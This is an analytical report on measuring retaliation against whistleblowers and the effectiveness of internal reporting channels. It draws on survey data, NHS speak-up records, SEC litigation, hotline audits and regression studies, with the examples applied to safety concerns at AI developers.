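Whether people sign their reports depends partly on what they expect to happen to them afterwards. To find out whether their fears are justified, a company could count how often retaliation happens, how often people believe they have experienced it, or how often they file a formal claim. These counts can be very different. For example, an engineer who misses a promotion because she complained about a weak test may blame a tight budget, while a colleague who misses one because of the budget may be sure it was retaliation. A count of claims will miss both of them unless they file.

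### Few claims, and fewer upheld

At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, retaliation claims made up 3.08 percent of reports in 2024 and 3.23 percent in 2025. These medians seem to cover only organisations that received at least one such claim. NAVEX gives a median of 0.61 percent for insider trading, but its 4,052 customers received only about 700 reports on that subject in total, so most must have received none and a median across all of them would be zero. Of all the reports NAVEX collected in 2025, 1.20 percent, or roughly 28,000, were about retaliation.

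Companies substantiated only 16 percent of retaliation claims in 2025, which means at most about 4,600 confirmed cases, or about one for every 500 reports of any kind. NAVEX itself warns that few claims do not necessarily mean a low risk.

The share of retaliation claims that companies uphold varies by region. Loveday, writing for NAVEX in *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*, reports that in 2024 organisations based in Europe upheld 32 percent of these claims, compared with 28 percent in Asia-Pacific and 17 percent in North America. Loveday suggests that investigators differ in rigour and that cultures differ in what they regard as retaliation. Europeans also report less often in general, so they may file only their strongest claims.

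### What reporters say in surveys

The usual source of data on perceived retaliation is the Global Business Ethics Survey, which the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American non-profit, runs among employees in many countries. According to Jaeger, in both the 2020 and 2023 editions, 46 percent of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation.

Suppose 1,000 people report a concern. If they resemble ECI's respondents, 460 will feel that they suffered for it. If their companies resemble NAVEX's customers, there will be 12 to 32 retaliation claims, and investigators will uphold two to five. The two sources cover different people and count different things, since someone can tell ECI about a conversation with a manager that no company logged. But these differences would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large.

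The survey figure is also hard to interpret. In the United States it was 22 percent in 2013 and 44 percent in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI)'s *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). Retaliation probably did not double in a few years, and ECI's 2017 update to its research may explain part of the jump. Wording matters too. EY's *Global Integrity Report* asked whether people had faced or witnessed retaliation, and four in ten board members said yes, compared with only 16 percent of employees. Directors may see more cases, or the two groups may interpret the question differently.

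### Why the two figures are so far apart

Much retaliation is too minor for a formal case. IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012) describes an earlier American survey in which the harms ranged from snubs by colleagues to pay cuts. An engineer can hardly open a case over being left out of one planning meeting, but being left out for a year may hurt her career more than a formal warning.

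Motive is hard to prove even when the harm is documented. Suppose her rating drops from "exceeds expectations" to "meets expectations" four months after she reported the weak test. Her manager says that she missed two deadlines, which is true. To uphold her claim, an investigator would have to decide that the manager would have overlooked the deadlines if she hadn't reported the test, and the manager may not know that himself. (Disputed dismissals at AI developers raise the same difficulty.) Internal investigators don't have to apply SB 53's burden of proof, which favours the employee, so a claim that would succeed in court can still be recorded as "unsubstantiated" in the company's figures.

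The investigators also work for the same employer as the accused manager. Someone who has just faced retaliation for using a channel has little reason to use it again, especially if the same team will read the second report.

Surveys can err in the other direction, by overcounting retaliation. A person who has reported their manager will be alert to slights, and may see one in a reorganisation that affected everybody. If a company lays off a tenth of its staff at random, about a tenth of the people who reported will lose their jobs, and many of them will suspect that the report was the reason. ECI (2021) is careful to call its measure the retaliation "perceived by employees". The true figure could well be below 46 percent, though some victims never learn why they missed a promotion, so the survey doesn't count their cases either.

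When a company asks about retaliation also affects what it finds. The National Law Review's *Ethics Survey Underscores Challenges that Corporate Whistleblowers Face* describes a survey in which 72 percent of employees who said they had experienced retaliation said it came within three weeks of their first report. A check 30 to 45 days after a case closes, which OpenAI sometimes makes, would therefore come after most of this harm had begun, and often before the next annual pay review. Three weeks is also about how long it takes to notice a manager's coldness, but a missed promotion might not come to light for a year, and by then the employee may no longer connect it with the report.

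### Detriment in England's health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) records something between a survey answer and a formal claim. More than 1,500 "Freedom to Speak Up guardians" in hospitals and other healthcare organisations take concerns in confidence, often from workers who have already tried another route. Guardians note whether each case involves "perceived detriment", meaning that the worker feels they have suffered for speaking up. Nobody has to rule on whether the worker is right. Guardians also ask workers for feedback, including whether they would speak up again. The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) gives the national totals:

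| Year | Cases | With perceived detriment | Share | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 361 | 5.1% | – |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 544 | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 856 | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 1,285 | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | 1,106 | 2.9% | 79.6% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 1,104 | 2.9% | 75.9% |

In the foreword to the office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), a minister found it encouraging that the share reporting detriment had stayed low while cases rose, "which suggests that progress is being made". That may be so, but the mix of cases has also changed. Patient safety featured in 32 percent of cases in 2017/18 and 17.5 percent in 2025/26, while cases about workers' own safety or wellbeing rose from 13.5 percent in 2021/22 to 40.7 percent. If managers are more likely to retaliate against a report about dangerous care than one about workload,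 the share with detriment would fall even if they treated each kind of report as before.

The count probably also misses harm that begins after a worker's last contact with the guardian. It also depends on who goes to a guardian. GSL's *Turning data into intelligence*, an analysis of guardian cases, found that guardians had fewer cases where staff rated the speaking-up culture more highly, and argues that some conclusions people draw from the national data are unsound. At a hospital where managers settle most concerns themselves, the guardian may see mainly people whose managers handled their concerns badly. Such a hospital could have a higher share of cases with detriment than one where managers listen to nobody.

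The feedback suggests the opposite of the minister's reading, since the share who would speak up again has fallen by more than nine percentage points since 2019/20. The office's last report, *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), nevertheless describes a figure of 74.1 percent for the first half of the year as "sustained confidence". Few workers (2.8 percent) say that they would not speak up again. Most of the change is in the share who don't know, which rose from 6.5 to 14.3 percent. Some of this could be an artefact of the records system the office introduced in April 2025, because guardians may now log unclear answers differently. There were also only 10,387 pieces of feedback for 37,770 cases, and a nurse whose manager drove her out probably did not fill in the form.

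The same report describes temporary workers who feared losing future shifts or placements if they spoke up. If an agency simply stops calling a worker, there is no dismissal or bad rating to examine. Contractors whom an AI developer pays to attack its models are in much the same position, and a measure that covers only employees would miss retaliation against them.

The National Guardian's Office was due to close in June 2026. The NHS kept guardians in its standard contract for 2026/27.

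### Comparing reporters with their colleagues

A company can look for retaliation by checking whether people who reported a concern do worse in pay, performance ratings, promotions and departures than similar colleagues who did not. It already has these records, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to complain.

The first step is to list everyone who raised a concern or helped an investigation, and when they did so. For each person, an analyst picks perhaps three colleagues with a similar job, seniority, length of service, pay and recent ratings. The analyst must choose them using only information from before the report, and without knowing what happened afterward. The analyst then compares the two groups after 12 and 24 months. Twelve months covers one round of pay and promotion decisions at most companies, and the second year can reveal retaliation by a manager who waited until the case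 was forgotten.

For anything with a value before and after, such as a rating, the estimate is the difference between the two groups' changes:

effect = (R₁ − R₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here R₀ and R₁ are the reporters' average ratings before and after, and C₀ and C₁ are their colleagues' averages. If the reporters go from 3.8 to 3.4 while their colleagues go from 3.8 to 3.7, the effect is −0.4 − (−0.1) = −0.3. The analyst should first compare the share of reporters who left with the share of colleagues who left, because people who have left no longer receive ratings. If the worst-treated reporters quit within six months, the ratings of those who remain may look normal.

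The main difficulty is that employees choose whether to report. An employee who is already unhappy or quarrelling with a manager may be more likely both to report and to leave, which would look like retaliation when there was none. The bias can also run the other way. If only top performers with secure positions dare to report, they may keep doing well despite some retaliation, and the comparison will miss it. Matching on past ratings helps with both problems but can't remove them, because nobody records how unhappy an employee was before reporting. It also makes sense to look at trends over the two years before the report, because the report can't have started a decline in ratings that was already under way.

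Another check looks at reporters whose managers never learned who had reported. Those managers can't have retaliated, so if these reporters also leave at twice the usual rate, the cause is probably something about the people who report. But the company needs a reliable record of who knew, and managers may guess without being told. The analysis also can't include fully anonymous reporters, because the company can't look up their pay without knowing who they are.

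Colleagues on the same team are a good comparison group for reporters because they share a manager and workload, but the manager may suspect them too, or may close down the whole team. Colleagues on other teams don't face these risks but are less similar to the reporters. A company afraid of being sued may treat known reporters unusually gently for a year, which is another reason to follow them for two years.

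The analysis requires names, so someone outside the reporters' management should do it. Anyone who wanted to retaliate could use a spreadsheet that matches reporters to their salaries.

With few cases, the comparison can detect only very large effects. Suppose a fifth of a developer's staff normally leave within two years, and ten people have reported safety concerns, which would take five years at the two reports a year estimated earlier. Without retaliation, two of the ten would leave on average, but four or more would leave about 12 percent of the time by chance, and five or more about 3 percent of the time. If retaliation doubled the chance of leaving to 40 percent, five or more would leave only 37 percent of the time, so an analyst who inferred retaliation only from five or more departures would usually miss it. To detect such a doubling 80 percent of the time, the analyst would need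 about 80 reporters and 80 colleagues to compare them with, and that many reports would take about 40 years.

The company could instead include reports on every subject. At 66 a year, it would have enough in less than two years. But the results would mostly show how the company treats people who complain about pay or rude colleagues, and the company might treat them much better than someone who delays a launch. For safety concerns, the sensible course is to have an independent person review what happened to each reporter after one year and again after two, talk to them, and ask their managers to explain any setback. Ten careful case histories are too few to estimate a rate of retaliation, but they could reveal, for example, that the same executive was behind four departures.

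### Is it riskier to report inside the company?

Advocates for whistleblowers often warn employees against internal channels, citing two figures. AIWI states that 95 percent of retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involve people who first reported internally, and that in 75 percent of successful SEC cases in 2021 the whistleblower had also done so. The odds that someone had reported internally are therefore 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, in the retaliation cases and 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, among the successful whistleblowers. The first odds are about 6 times the second, which makes it look as though reporting internally multiplies the risk of retaliation sixfold.

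The 95 percent figure matches one in *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, and probably does not come from the SEC. Kohn, Petit and colleagues counted published decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts. The record showed how the person had reported in 102 cases. Of these people, 91 percent had reported only inside the company, 5 percent only to the government and 4 percent to both. Rulings on the merits found illegal retaliation in 19 of the cases, and in 18 of those (95 percent) the person had reported only internally. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 74 to nearly 100 percent.

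Kohn represents whistleblowers and chairs the National Whistleblower Center. The center was campaigning to extend Dodd-Frank's protection to internal reporters when Schweller (2024) announced the research in *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases*. This advocacy is no reason to doubt the count, but it helps explain why the count spread so widely.

The 75 percent figure comes from the SEC, which pays awards to people whose information leads to large fines. The SEC's *2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021) records awards to 108 people. According to a passage reproduced by the National Law Review, about 60 percent were current or former insiders of the company they reported, and more than 75 percent of those insiders had raised the matter internally "or understood that their supervisor or relevant compliance personnel knew". The figure is therefore based on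 about 65 people, and some of the roughly 49 counted as internal reporters may have told nobody at the company. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb pointed out that the share of successful insiders who reported internally was lower than before. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) no longer gives this share, but it states that reporting internally can increase an award.

The two groups hardly overlap. Everyone who wins an SEC award has gone to the SEC, which excludes people who reported only internally, and they make up nine-tenths of the retaliation cases. Comparing the risks of internal and external reporting would require knowing how many people used each route and what share of them suffered retaliation. For example, if 10,000 people report internally and 95 of them win retaliation cases, while 200 report externally and five win, 95 percent of the cases are internal,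 but the external reporters face more than twice the risk.

Nobody has those totals, but other published figures can stand in for the SEC's 75 percent, and the ratio changes drastically:

| Comparison group | Reported internally | Odds | Ratio to 19 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders who won SEC awards in 2021 | 75% | 3 to 1 | 6.3 |
| SEC award winners, as the Supreme Court cited them in 2018 | 80% | 4 to 1 | 4.8 |
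| SEC award winners in another count after that ruling | 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 3.4 |
| Employees who sued under the False Claims Act | 89.7% | 8.7 to 1 | 2.2 |
| Employees in a general survey | 98% | 49 to 1 | 0.4 |

The 80 percent is from Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* and the 85 percent from the National Law Review. The False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, and the 89.7 percent is from a study by the National Whistleblower Center, which used it to show that whistleblowers do try internal channels first. The last row uses a poll of 4,600 employees, cited in Posner's *Are Most Whistleblowers Just Rogue Employees Out For a Buck?*, in which only 2 percent reported misconduct externally. If that means 2 percent of the people who reported at all, internal reporting appears safer. None of these groups properly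 matches the retaliation cases, so the 0.4 is no more reliable than the 6.3.

There is still good reason to think that going to the SEC can be safer, as Kohn and colleagues also argue, because a whistleblower can do so anonymously through a lawyer, and an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know about. But internal channels can sometimes offer anonymity too. Their count is better evidence for the narrower claim that most people who end up in court over retaliation under these laws never went to the government, so a law that protects only those who did would leave most of the people who need protection without it.

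### What *Digital Realty* changed

Dodd-Frank has been such a law since the *Digital Realty* ruling. Paul Somers sued his former employer, Digital Realty Trust, for retaliation but had not reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled against him 9–0 on 21 February 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018).

Sarbanes-Oxley still protects employees who report securities violations internally, but Somers could not use it because he had not complained to the Secretary of Labor within 180 days of losing his job. Accounting Today's *Corporate whistleblower protections cut by Supreme Court* notes that Dodd-Frank gives people more time to file and allows larger awards. The ruling therefore left internal reporters still protected from retaliation, but with less time to file and smaller possible awards, which may also make employers a little less careful. The danger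 is greatest for someone who reports internally and waits for an answer before deciding whether to go to the SEC, since retaliation often comes within weeks.

For AI employees, the ruling matters if the concern involves a securities violation, such as a company telling investors it had run a test for biological-weapons risks that it had actually skipped. An engineer who only thinks a test was too weak usually has no securities violation to report, so Dodd-Frank wouldn't protect her even if she went to the SEC first. Her protection depends on laws such as California's.

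The ruling also makes it harder to measure retaliation by counting lawsuits. People who report only internally can no longer win under Dodd-Frank, so they should largely disappear from the law's successful cases after 2018, even if companies treat them no better than before.

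## How can problems that nobody reported be found?

Someone who expects retaliation may say nothing, which leaves the case system with no report to count or follow up. A company can still look for unreported problems by asking staff what they have seen, sending invented reports to its own channel, or finding out who foresaw a known failure.

### Asking staff what they saw

The most useful survey questions are about things that have already happened. Did you see something in the past year that could cause serious harm? Did you tell anyone? Whom did you tell, or why did you tell nobody? The answers give the silence rate:

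silence rate = people who saw a problem and told nobody able to act on it ÷ people who saw a problem

If 50 engineers saw a problem and 32 of them told a manager or the compliance team, the silence rate is 18 out of 50, or 36 percent. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) covers 2,845 Americans who work for businesses. Of these, 46 percent had observed misconduct, and 64 percent of the observers had reported it, so the silence rate was also 36 percent. ECI's margin of error of 1.8 percentage points applies to the whole sample. The margin for the silence rate is about 2.6 points, because only about 1,300 people had observed misconduct.

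The American silence rate has risen by 11 points since 2017, when it was 25 percent. Reporting fell for all 21 kinds of misconduct that ECI compared, including violations of health and safety rules. ECI's global edition, *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), found a lower silence rate, with a median of 28 percent across 42 countries.

Gallup surveyed 21,543 American employees in May 2024 and got a very different result. According to Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*, only 23 percent had first-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour in the past year, and 57 percent of those had not reported it.

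| Survey | Saw a problem | Silence rate | Silent witnesses per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, list of specific kinds of misconduct | 46% | 36% | 166 |
| 42 countries, list of specific kinds of misconduct | 65% | 28% | 182 |
| United States, "unethical behavior" in general | 23% | 57% | 131 |

The wording probably explains much of the difference. A list reminds people of incidents they would not otherwise have mentioned. ECI also groups all kinds of misconduct together, so someone who saw four kinds and reported one probably counts as having reported. The two American surveys are much closer on the number of silent witnesses per 1,000 employees than on the silence rate. EY asked about silence directly, and 19 percent of employees said that in the past two years they had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct. That is a share of all employees, most of whom may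 have had nothing to report, so it is not directly comparable with the 57 percent.

An AI developer would need its own list, with items such as a skipped test, a test that was too weak, a result missing from a safety report, and a safeguard someone had switched off. The engineer with the weak test doesn't think anyone behaved unethically, so she could truthfully answer "no" to Gallup's question.

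The survey should also ask whom people told. *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, 2022) cites ECI figures from 2021 in which 44 percent of people who reported misconduct went to their supervisor, 27 percent to another manager and 25 percent to an ethics or compliance department. If those shares held in 2023, when 64 of every 100 American witnesses told somebody, only about 16 of the 100 told the department that usually runs the case system.

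People keep quiet for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In Gallup's survey, 22 percent of those who kept quiet thought nothing would happen, 20 percent feared retaliation, and 9 percent had reported something before and regretted it. Better anonymity might help those who feared retaliation but would do little for those who thought nothing would happen. Leaders and managers were also more likely to report what they knew (55 percent) than other employees (39 percent).

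A silence rate measures the share of people who keep quiet, though, and a company mainly wants to know how many problems go unreported. If three engineers know about a skipped test and each has a 36 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all three do is only about 5 percent if they decide independently (0.36³ ≈ 0.05). In practice it will be higher, because the three probably fear the same manager. If only one engineer knows, the chance is 36 percent. The survey should therefore ask how many other people knew about the problem.

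### Who answers, and how honestly

England's NHS Staff Survey, one of the largest surveys of any workforce, received more than 700,000 responses in autumn 2025. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, reports that 71.1 percent of respondents would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5 percent were confident that their organisation would address them. So at least 15.6 percent felt secure raising concerns but were not confident that they would be addressed. The year before, the figures were 71.5 and 56.8 percent, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025). When the survey asked about concerns of any kind, fewer respondents felt safe to speak up (60.3 percent) or expected action (47.6 percent), according to Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published*.

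These questions measure confidence. They can't be used to calculate a silence rate because they don't ask whether the person ever had a concern or what they did about it. They are still useful for comparing workplaces. For example, about 70 percent of staff in community health trusts felt safe to speak up about anything, compared with 54 percent in ambulance trusts.

Only 49 percent of NHS staff answered the staff survey, according to Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure on staffing levels, wellbeing and engagement*. Out of every 100 staff, about 35 said they would feel secure raising a clinical concern, 14 answered but did not say so, and 51 did not answer. The true share who feel secure could in principle be anywhere from 35 to 86 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who have given up on their employer are probably less likely to fill in its survey.

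Nonresponse can also distort a silence rate. Suppose 240 of a developer's 400 research staff answer a survey, and 60 of them saw a problem, of whom 18 told nobody. The measured silence rate is 30 percent. If the other 160 staff saw problems just as often, there are 40 more witnesses, and if half of those told nobody, the true rate is 38 percent. The survey also misses former employees unless the company sends it to them, and some may have left because of what they saw.

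People also have to believe their answers are anonymous. An engineer who kept quiet because she feared her manager won't want to admit to her employer that she knew about the weak test, especially if the survey asks for her team and years of service. ECI avoids part of this problem by recruiting people through online panels rather than through their employers, but a panel will rarely include enough people from one AI developer to be useful.

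A developer could instead use the method from the Bangladeshi garment factories and have the survey change some answers to "yes" at random. This makes the estimate less precise. Suppose all 200 people in a department answer, 25 of them admit they kept quiet about a problem, and every answer has a 20 percent chance of becoming a "yes". The developer would expect about 60 yeses, which would lead it to the correct estimate that 12.5 percent had kept quiet. But because the number of random yeses varies, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 6 to 19 percent.

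Questions about what people *would* do are less reliable. Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026), a law firm's survey of more than 1,000 Americans, found that 33 percent said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting. Outten & Golden also cites a survey by the ethics company Ethisphere, in which nine in ten employees said they would be willing to report misconduct, but half of those who had witnessed it stayed silent. Some of this gap is wishful thinking, but people who have witnessed misconduct are also more likely to work in places where it is common and reporting is risky. Employees elsewhere may be right about what they would do.

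Surveying executives is a poor substitute for surveying staff. In a comparison of British, Australian and Irish surveys, employers took a more optimistic view of whistleblowing than employees did (summarised in Kierans, Lewis and Vandekerckhove, 2021, *Selected Papers from the International Whistleblowing Research Network Conference at Maynooth University*).

### Calling 250 hotlines

Some people try to report a problem but fail because the phone number is wrong. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School looked for such failures by contacting companies' hotlines himself. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) reports that a fifth of companies had some obstacle to reporting and about a tenth did not respond in good time. An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), describes the method and results in more detail.

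Soltes randomly chose 250 of 685 large and medium-sized American companies. Smaller companies are less likely to have a compliance department, so the sample probably makes hotlines look better than they are in general.

He first checked whether he could reach each channel. He rang the phone lines and said he wanted to report misconduct anonymously. When the person answering agreed that this was possible, he promised to call back. He also followed the links to the web forms. He could not test nineteen companies, in some cases because the contact details were behind a staff login.

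He met at least one obstacle at 49 of the other 231 companies, and most of the obstacles were on the web. Twenty links led only to the general site of a hotline provider, whose staff told callers to ask their company for the right address. Thirteen forms were incomplete, for example because they required a location but did not list the company's own. Two phone lines were dead, and emails to four addresses bounced. One "anonymous" address accepted messages only from company email accounts. At another company, the woman who answered the phone said he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an "anonymous" report.

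Many of these obstacles would only delay a determined person. About 16 of the faults were ones that Soltes regards as serious enough to break a channel, so at most about 7 percent of the companies he tested had a broken channel, and some of those had another that worked. Surprisingly, obstacles were more common at companies that a statistical model predicted would have stronger financial controls. Soltes suggests that fewer people may need the hotline at those companies, so a fault could go unnoticed for longer. An AI developer that gets two safety reports a year could have a broken form for months before anyone tried to use it.

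Soltes then sent written inquiries over two months in 2017, using web forms, or email where there was no form. He had also planned to phone, but call-takers wrote down the same report so differently that each company would have received a different question. Experienced compliance officers helped him choose realistic scenarios and make his drafts less polished, since real reports are seldom polished.

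The first writer said a city councillor with influence over zoning had asked to use the company's car park for an event at his child's school. The second said a supervisor wanted to hold back invoices to help the quarter's budget. The third had seen a photo of a colleague at a white-supremacist rally with a swastika sign. The fourth didn't drink for religious reasons and feared losing client work to colleagues who did. Each message ended by asking for guidance, which gave the company a reason to reply.

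| Inquiry | Number sent | Closed or unanswered after two weeks | Average response time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 |
| Invoices | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 |
| Rally | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 |
| Drinking with clients | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 |

Companies responded to about 90 percent of the 638 inquiries, which is evidence against the view that most hotlines are just for show. But they often disagreed about the answer. Most asked for more details about the car park, while 46 answered outright, split almost evenly between yes and no. One saw no reason to object, and another said its rules specifically prohibited it. Some companies thought holding back invoices could be fraud, while others considered it ordinary cash management. Companies called the matter serious in 18 percent of replies signed by a named person and 4 percent of other replies. Two companies told the writer to take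 the invoice question to human resources.

Soltes could not see how any case ended, because he never answered the companies' follow-up questions. A company could reply within a day and then do nothing.

### The ethics of a false alarm

Soltes's university decided that the study did not involve human subjects, because he was writing to companies. This is a fine distinction, since people had to read and answer the messages. Its lawyers were more worried, mainly about fraudulent misrepresentation, so Soltes asked about things that had not happened yet, used words such as "suppose", and agreed not to publish the companies' names. If a form required him to say whether he was an employee, he left the default answer but added that he did not want to give his position.

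These precautions did not prevent all the harm. One company answered the question about the invoice by saying it had hired an outside forensics expert. The message about the rally could also have led managers to look for a neo-Nazi who didn't exist.

A developer that tests its own channel, as Anthropic has promised to do, has fewer of these problems. It can approve the deception in advance, tell staff that tests take place, and follow a case to the end, which Soltes could not do. The tester might describe a two-day test of a model for biological-weapons risk and ask whether that was enough for a launch.

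The tester should send the message from outside the office network, without a company account, since a contractor may have to do the same. The developer can then see whether the message reached someone who understands biological testing or went to HR, how many days passed before a person replied, and whether that left time to delay the launch. The developer should also check whether the investigator forwarded the message to the team's manager, which could expose a real reporter. A second message could accuse the executive who normally receives the reports, to test whether that message goes to somebody else.

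A channel that handles twelve monthly tests without a mistake could still be failing as often as 22 percent of the time, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Twelve tests would also outnumber the two real safety reports expected in a year, so reviewers might start to assume that any alarming message was a drill. A director or outside auditor should keep a sealed list of the tests and reveal each one before anybody delays a launch or questions a team. The company must also leave the tests out of its published count of reports, which would otherwise be seven times the true number.

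### Working back from a failure

A look-back starts with a problem that the company has confirmed, however it was discovered. At ADT, which sells security systems, investigators working on a case of stolen company assets found more than seven related hotline calls from the previous two years that nobody had properly followed up. Soltes quotes the company's forensic audit manager, who put the loss at more than $100,000 and thought it might have been only $7,000 if ADT had investigated the first call. The hotline was receiving over 100 allegations of fraud a year, so it would have seemed to work well if judged by the number of reports.

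Suppose outside researchers show, a month after a launch, that a model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon. A reviewer would ask who had doubts about the test, when they had them, whom they told and what that person did. The answers show where the concern stopped:

| What the reviewer finds | What needs attention |
|---|---|
| Nobody had noticed the weakness | The tests and the people who design them, since there was nothing to report |
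| An engineer noticed and told nobody | Fear, or a belief that reporting is useless |
| An engineer told her manager, who took it no further | How managers pass on concerns |
| The compliance team received a report and closed it | The quality of reviews |
| An executive knew and launched anyway | The decision, which may have been reasonable on the evidence at the time |

After a failure, people's memories are weak evidence of who had noticed the problem. Some people will overstate how worried they were, while those who kept quiet have a good reason to say they never noticed. Messages and test notes from before the launch are better evidence. It also helps to promise that nobody will face discipline for having said nothing, and to interview people who have since left the company.

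The reviewer should look at some successful launches in the same way. If engineers had similar doubts before every launch, the doubts before the failed one were less of a warning than they seem.

Serious accidents are rare, so a developer would also have to count smaller failures, such as a safeguard that outside testers broke or a published result that the developer had to correct. Even then it would have few cases. If the channel had received a warning in three of ten cases, the true share of failures it receives warnings about could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

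### Estimating what nobody found

Look-backs can't cover failures that never come to light. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of problems.

Suppose auditors examine a developer's tests and find 20 problems. Over the same period, staff report 12 problems through the channel, and six problems are on both lists. The channel therefore caught six of the auditors' 20, or 30 percent. If it caught the same share of the problems that the auditors missed, its 12 reports are 30 percent of the total:

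total = (20 × 12) ÷ 6 = 40

The two lists contain 26 different problems (20 + 12 − 6), so about 14 remain that neither the auditors nor the staff reported.

This works only if the two sources are independent, meaning that a problem the auditors find is no more or less likely than any other to come through the channel. Often that won't be true, because some problems are easy for everyone to spot. Suppose there are really 80 problems, of which 20 are obvious and 60 are subtle:

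| | Problems | Auditors find | Channel receives | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 14 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Subtle | 60 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 12 | 6 |

The sources are independent within each row, and the totals are the same as before. The formula still estimates that there are 40 problems and that the channel catches 30 percent of them, but there are actually 80, and the channel catches 15 percent.

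Tips to the auditors cause the same kind of error. If the auditors found four of the six shared problems only because the compliance team had told them where to look, those four should not count as audit findings. That leaves 16 findings and two matches, which gives an estimate of 96 problems. The auditors therefore need to choose what to examine without seeing the reports.

The formula can also overestimate the number of problems. Staff may not bother to report something that they expect an audit to find, or the company may fix reported problems before the auditors arrive. Both reduce the overlap between the reports and the audit findings. If the overlap fell from six problems to three, the formula would give a total of 80 when there were only 40.

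Even if the sources are independent, with only six matches out of 20, chance alone means the total could be anywhere from the 26 known problems to about 100. Somebody also has to decide whether an auditor's "insufficient testing" and an engineer's "they gave up after two days" describe the same problem. One more match would lower the estimate from 40 to 34, and one fewer would raise it to 48.

The channel missed 14 of the 20 problems that the auditors found. The estimate doesn't explain why, but the company can look back at each one to find out. If nobody on the staff had noticed eight of the 14, no channel could have caught those eight. The channel would then have received six of the 12 problems that somebody knew about, or 50 percent. The company can ask the people who knew about the other six why they didn't report them.

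## Do companies with well-used channels have fewer failures?

Surveys, test reports and look-backs usually examine one company at a time. With records from many companies, researchers can instead test whether companies whose staff report more get into less trouble afterwards. Stubben and Welch (2020) did this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, using nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, all customers of NAVEX. Companies that received more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits (ones large enough to matter to investors), and the amounts were lower.

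### How large the differences are

The sizes of these associations come from a 2018 draft of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018) lists three ways in which the draft measured how actively a company used its system: the number of reports per employee, how much of the form reporters filled in, and how often managers opened each case file. Stubben and Welch then compared use in one year with lawsuits in later years. In simplified form, the regression is

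later lawsuits = a + b × use this year + c × company characteristics + error

The characteristics include size, because large companies get sued more. The number b is the association between use and lawsuits among companies that are otherwise similar on those characteristics. Stubben and Welch give these results for a company whose use is one standard deviation higher:

| | Following year | Following three years |
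|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

A standard deviation measures how much companies differ from one another. If use followed a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above average would have a busier channel than about five in six companies. With use one standard deviation higher, a company with 50 pending lawsuits would have about two fewer the next year, and one that would have paid $100 million in settlements over three years would pay about $80 million. The difference in lawsuits is small, but the difference in settlements is large enough to matter financially.

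Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives 3.8 and 9.1 percent for the first year, so the figures changed slightly between versions. Their direction matters more, and it is the same over one year and three years. It also did not change when the published paper added government fines and more companies.

Other results are less certain. NAVEX Global states that companies with more internal reports had fewer external ones, but Stubben and Welch's summary makes the weaker claim that they found no evidence of *more* external reports. Detailed reports also may not indicate a healthy system. The draft counted them as evidence of active use, but Welch and Stubben (2020) say in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* that their second study found reports with few details particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them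 that some people send a vague report to see who responds, then explain the rest in person. The link between more reports and lower fines and fewer lawsuits is safer to rely on because it appears in the published paper's abstract.

### Why this is still a correlation

One obvious concern is that lawsuits and reports affect each other. Stubben and Welch have a good answer to one version of this concern. If serious problems caused both, companies with more reports would have more lawsuits, but they have fewer. Such a bias would therefore hide some of a channel's benefit. Comparing this year's reports with later lawsuits also helps, but only partly, because lawsuits can stay pending for years, and some of those pending next year may have begun before this year's reports arrived.

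A harder problem is that well-run companies may both invite reports and break fewer rules. The draft found that companies that actively used their systems tended to be older and more profitable, with fewer employees. Companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, and so did companies whose accounts relied more on management's discretion, a possible sign of manipulated earnings. Researchers can control for some of these differences in the regression, but nobody has data on how conscientious the managers are.

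With every variable measured in standard deviations, the resulting error is

estimated effect = true effect + (effect of good management on lawsuits × correlation of good management with use)

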